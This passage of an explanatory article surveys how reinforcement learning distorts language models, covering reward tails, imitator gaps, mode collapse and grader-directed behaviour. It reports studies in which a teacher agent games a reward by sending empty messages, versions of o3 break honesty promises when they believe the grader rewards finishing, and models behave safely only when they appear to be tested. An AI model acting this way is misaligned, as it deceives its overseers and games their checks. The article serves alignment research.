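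Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best of these one time in 100 would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only 0.02 or 0.03 points.

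Light-tailed errors are harmless in the long run only if they are unrelated to quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but scores mediocre ones erratically. The highest scores will go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to be in their favor, so selecting strongly for high scores brings quality back to average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind between error and quality explains the decline Gao and colleagues saw.

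A simple defence against the heavy-tailed failure is to limit how high a reward can go. But limits on reward can cause another distortion when extreme outcomes matter. For instance, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one if both received the lowest possible reward.

### An imitator that cannot rule things out

Even with a bounded reward, a model can stay close to its reference and still do something the people it imitates would never do, because the reference only approximates those people. Suppose a person never threatens anyone, but an imitator trained on limited data assigns threats a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that makes threats at exactly that rate has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

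Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gap becomes most serious in new situations. Their proof concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced a person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. It goes as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the person's past behaviour. Add an instruction to start maximising reward once some event that has never happened before takes place.
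2. Until that event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favour the original.
3. The modified program has less weight only because it is longer. Each extra bit halves its weight.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives a certain share of its probability to maximising reward. A policy that does so every time pays for the switch once, however long it continues.

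If the extra instruction takes 30 bits, its weight in the imitator is about one in a billion. The policy's total divergence from the imitator is then at most about 21 nats, however long it runs. More training data barely helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

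Nobody can build the ideal imitator, and the result is dangerous only if maximising the reward is harmful and the learner is capable enough to work out how. To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. The agent received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive.

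The trained teacher often sent empty messages. The student then tended to send an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral also predicted more empty messages, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence.

The researchers limited the total divergence to 10 in some runs and 20 in others. A limit of 10 allows a policy to adopt behaviour that the reference would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers ignore a student even that often. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher above those trained with a limit of 10 in 85 per cent of cases, and above those trained with a limit of 20 in 89 per cent. Making the conversation longer without raising the limit did not lessen the problem, so a low average divergence per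 token can be misleading.

This experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence was a simple policy, but for a different reason than in the proof, where a policy is simple because a short program can search for whatever earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. Suppose three plausible accounts of a person's behaviour give an action probabilities of 20, 5 and 0 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them, while the cautious one uses the lowest, zero. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than 100 per cent across all actions, and the cautious imitator asks a person for help the rest of the time. If the true account is among those it considers, any policy close to this reference is at least as close to the person's behaviour. But there is no practical way to compute the reference, and a system held this close to human behaviour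 might miss useful actions that no human would take.

### Familiar answers crowd out the rest

Reinforcement can also remove variety without making any single answer worse. One cause is the preferences of the people who compare answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raters tend to favour text to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that learns people's preferences perfectly will learn this one too, so collecting more comparisons does not remove it.

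The KL solution makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the reward for an answer is its usefulness $u$ plus a bonus for familiarity, with weight $a$:

$$r(y) = u(y) + a \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + a/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model splits 60 to 40 between two equally useful answers, the split becomes about 69 to 31 when $a$ equals beta, and about 88 to 12 when beta is a quarter of $a$. The penalty normally preserves the proportions among equally good answers, but it cannot here because the reward counts the reference model's preference a second time.

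Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a user who asks the model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model may still be able to produce many jokes even if it nearly always produces the same one when asked for a single joke.

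Most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from simply asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each. GPT-4o's coverage was 78 per cent with the Verbalized Sampling prompt and 93 per cent with the plain request. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, coverage was 89 and 92 per cent respectively. Adding probabilities to the plain request helped the Llama model slightly but made GPT-4o worse.

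Other defences change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep good but rare answers in the preference data, or that reward novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that, depending on the model and data, supervised fine-tuning can also leave answers more varied than the examples, so developers need to check that a model has lost variety before using these methods.

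### Many right answers, few survivors

Training with a program that marks answers right or wrong often reduces variety too, even though the program doesn't favour familiar text. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) traces this to the form of the reward. If 100 different answers are correct, a policy that always gives the same one gets as much reward as a policy that varies among all 100, so without a penalty the objective doesn't favour the more varied policy.

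With a very small KL penalty, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers. Dymetman argues that training misses this policy when the model cannot represent it exactly, as is usually the case. Training then produces an imperfect policy, and a small beta, the weight on the KL penalty, favors accuracy far more than variety.

His example has three correct answers and two wrong ones. The reference model gives the correct answers 10, 22 and 18 per cent of the time. Compare two policies that training might reach:

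| Policy | Correct answers | Share of each correct answer | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 93% | 19%, 41%, 33% | 0.44 |
| Narrow | 98% | 5%, 5%, 88% | 1.22 |

The narrow policy raises average reward by 0.05 and divergence by 0.78, so it scores higher overall whenever beta is below about 0.064. A developer who lowers beta to get more correct answers may lose most of the variety for a small gain in accuracy.

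Dymetman suggests training towards the ideal policy with the KL divergence taken in the other direction, which penalizes the model for leaving out correct answers. Deng and colleagues tested a reversed penalty based on a similar idea.

### Learning what the grader wants

The distortions described so far can occur in a model that has no concept of being scored. Recent reasoning models, however, sometimes write about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, while working on a task. A model is *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A model that decides not to cheat on a test because it believes the grader would notice is reward-seeking but is not reward hacking.

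Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader usually gives the same answers as one that aims to do the task properly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest.

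The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could still be honest, but its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The raw rates are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents discussed honesty and may have made the models more honest overall. The researchers suspect this is why both early rates were well below the level before the documents.

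A second test used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader over users or developers. Behaviour changed much less during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to whatever they had read.

Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

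*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find that reward-seeking rose during training. Olmo 3's training differed from o3's in too many ways to tell which difference explains the contrasting results, and for now the evidence of a rise applies only to o3.

### Which traits spread?

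Reinforcement can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. All it needs is for answers with that trait to score better on average. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the change in one round:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is how strongly training favours an answer, and bars denote averages. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user. A grader accepts 60 per cent of these and 50 per cent of the rest, and each round of training keeps only the accepted answers. The share of flattering answers rises to 23 per cent after one round and 61 per cent after ten.

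*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) checked the equation in a small simulated learner. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it occurred with good answers and less common when it occurred with bad ones. If no answer showed the trait, it could not change. The imitation prior therefore affects which side effects reinforcement can have, as well as which abilities it can reward.

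In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues set out a way to measure the pressures that make traits spread during training. They hope these measurements will help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety can make up for a low starting probability.

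A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose training has 100 rounds, and each round multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.2. A habit that works in only one environment gains weight only in the rounds that use that environment, while a general strategy gains weight in every round. If the general strategy starts out 10,000 times less likely than the habits, it stays that much less likely when there is only one environment. With two environments, it ends up about as likely as the habits, and with ten it almost completely replaces them.

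When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers usually make its training more varied. This can remove a habit that works only in some environments, but if the hypothesis is right, it may not correct a model that works out what each grader wants, because that model will do well in all of them.

A model's ordinary score may not show that reinforcement has distorted its behavior. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models in four test environments learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only when they seemed to be under test. Sometimes their ordinary score stayed level or improved while the shortcut spread, and some shortcuts became harder to remove once learned.

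### Changing what reinforcement favours

One defence is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not also teach the model to disobey. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cites this as one reason reward-seeking is far from certain to emerge. Højmark and colleagues are more cautious, and note that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

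Another approach is to reward good traits directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that this training improved results on several broader tests of alignment. They reproduced the main results with an open 20-billion-parameter model, which also became harder to lead astray with hostile role-play. The gains were much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

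Developers can also intervene before reinforcement starts. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement amplifies tendencies that are already strong. If real training works this way, giving a model good habits during pretraining and fine-tuning could influence how it behaves after reinforcement, even if the reward stays the same.

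### Distance is not quality

White noise can also distort what an adult finch learned from his tutor. His own standard for the song does not prevent the change, but it helps reverse it once the noise stops. Finches that could hear themselves lost almost all of the change in pitch within days, while finches that had learned such a change when already deaf did not return to their earlier pitch.

If developers turned off the reward and kept training with only the KL penalty, the model would also return to its earlier behaviour, because the penalty is zero only when the model matches the reference model. But it would lose its real improvements along with its distortions.

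While the reward is on, the penalty also does not depend on the quality of a response. If the reference model gives a helpful correction 1 per cent of the time and a trick that fools the grader 1 per cent of the time, raising either to 50 per cent produces the same divergence of 1.61. If the grader scores the trick higher, the penalty does not favour the correction.

New human comparisons are closer to the finch's standard, since people can judge the model's latest answers whether or not they resemble the old ones. But developers have to keep collecting them, and raters have their own biases, including a preference for familiar text. A finch makes his comparison whenever he hears himself sing, though he can be wrong too. Birds with artificially implanted memories practised syllables of the wrong length.
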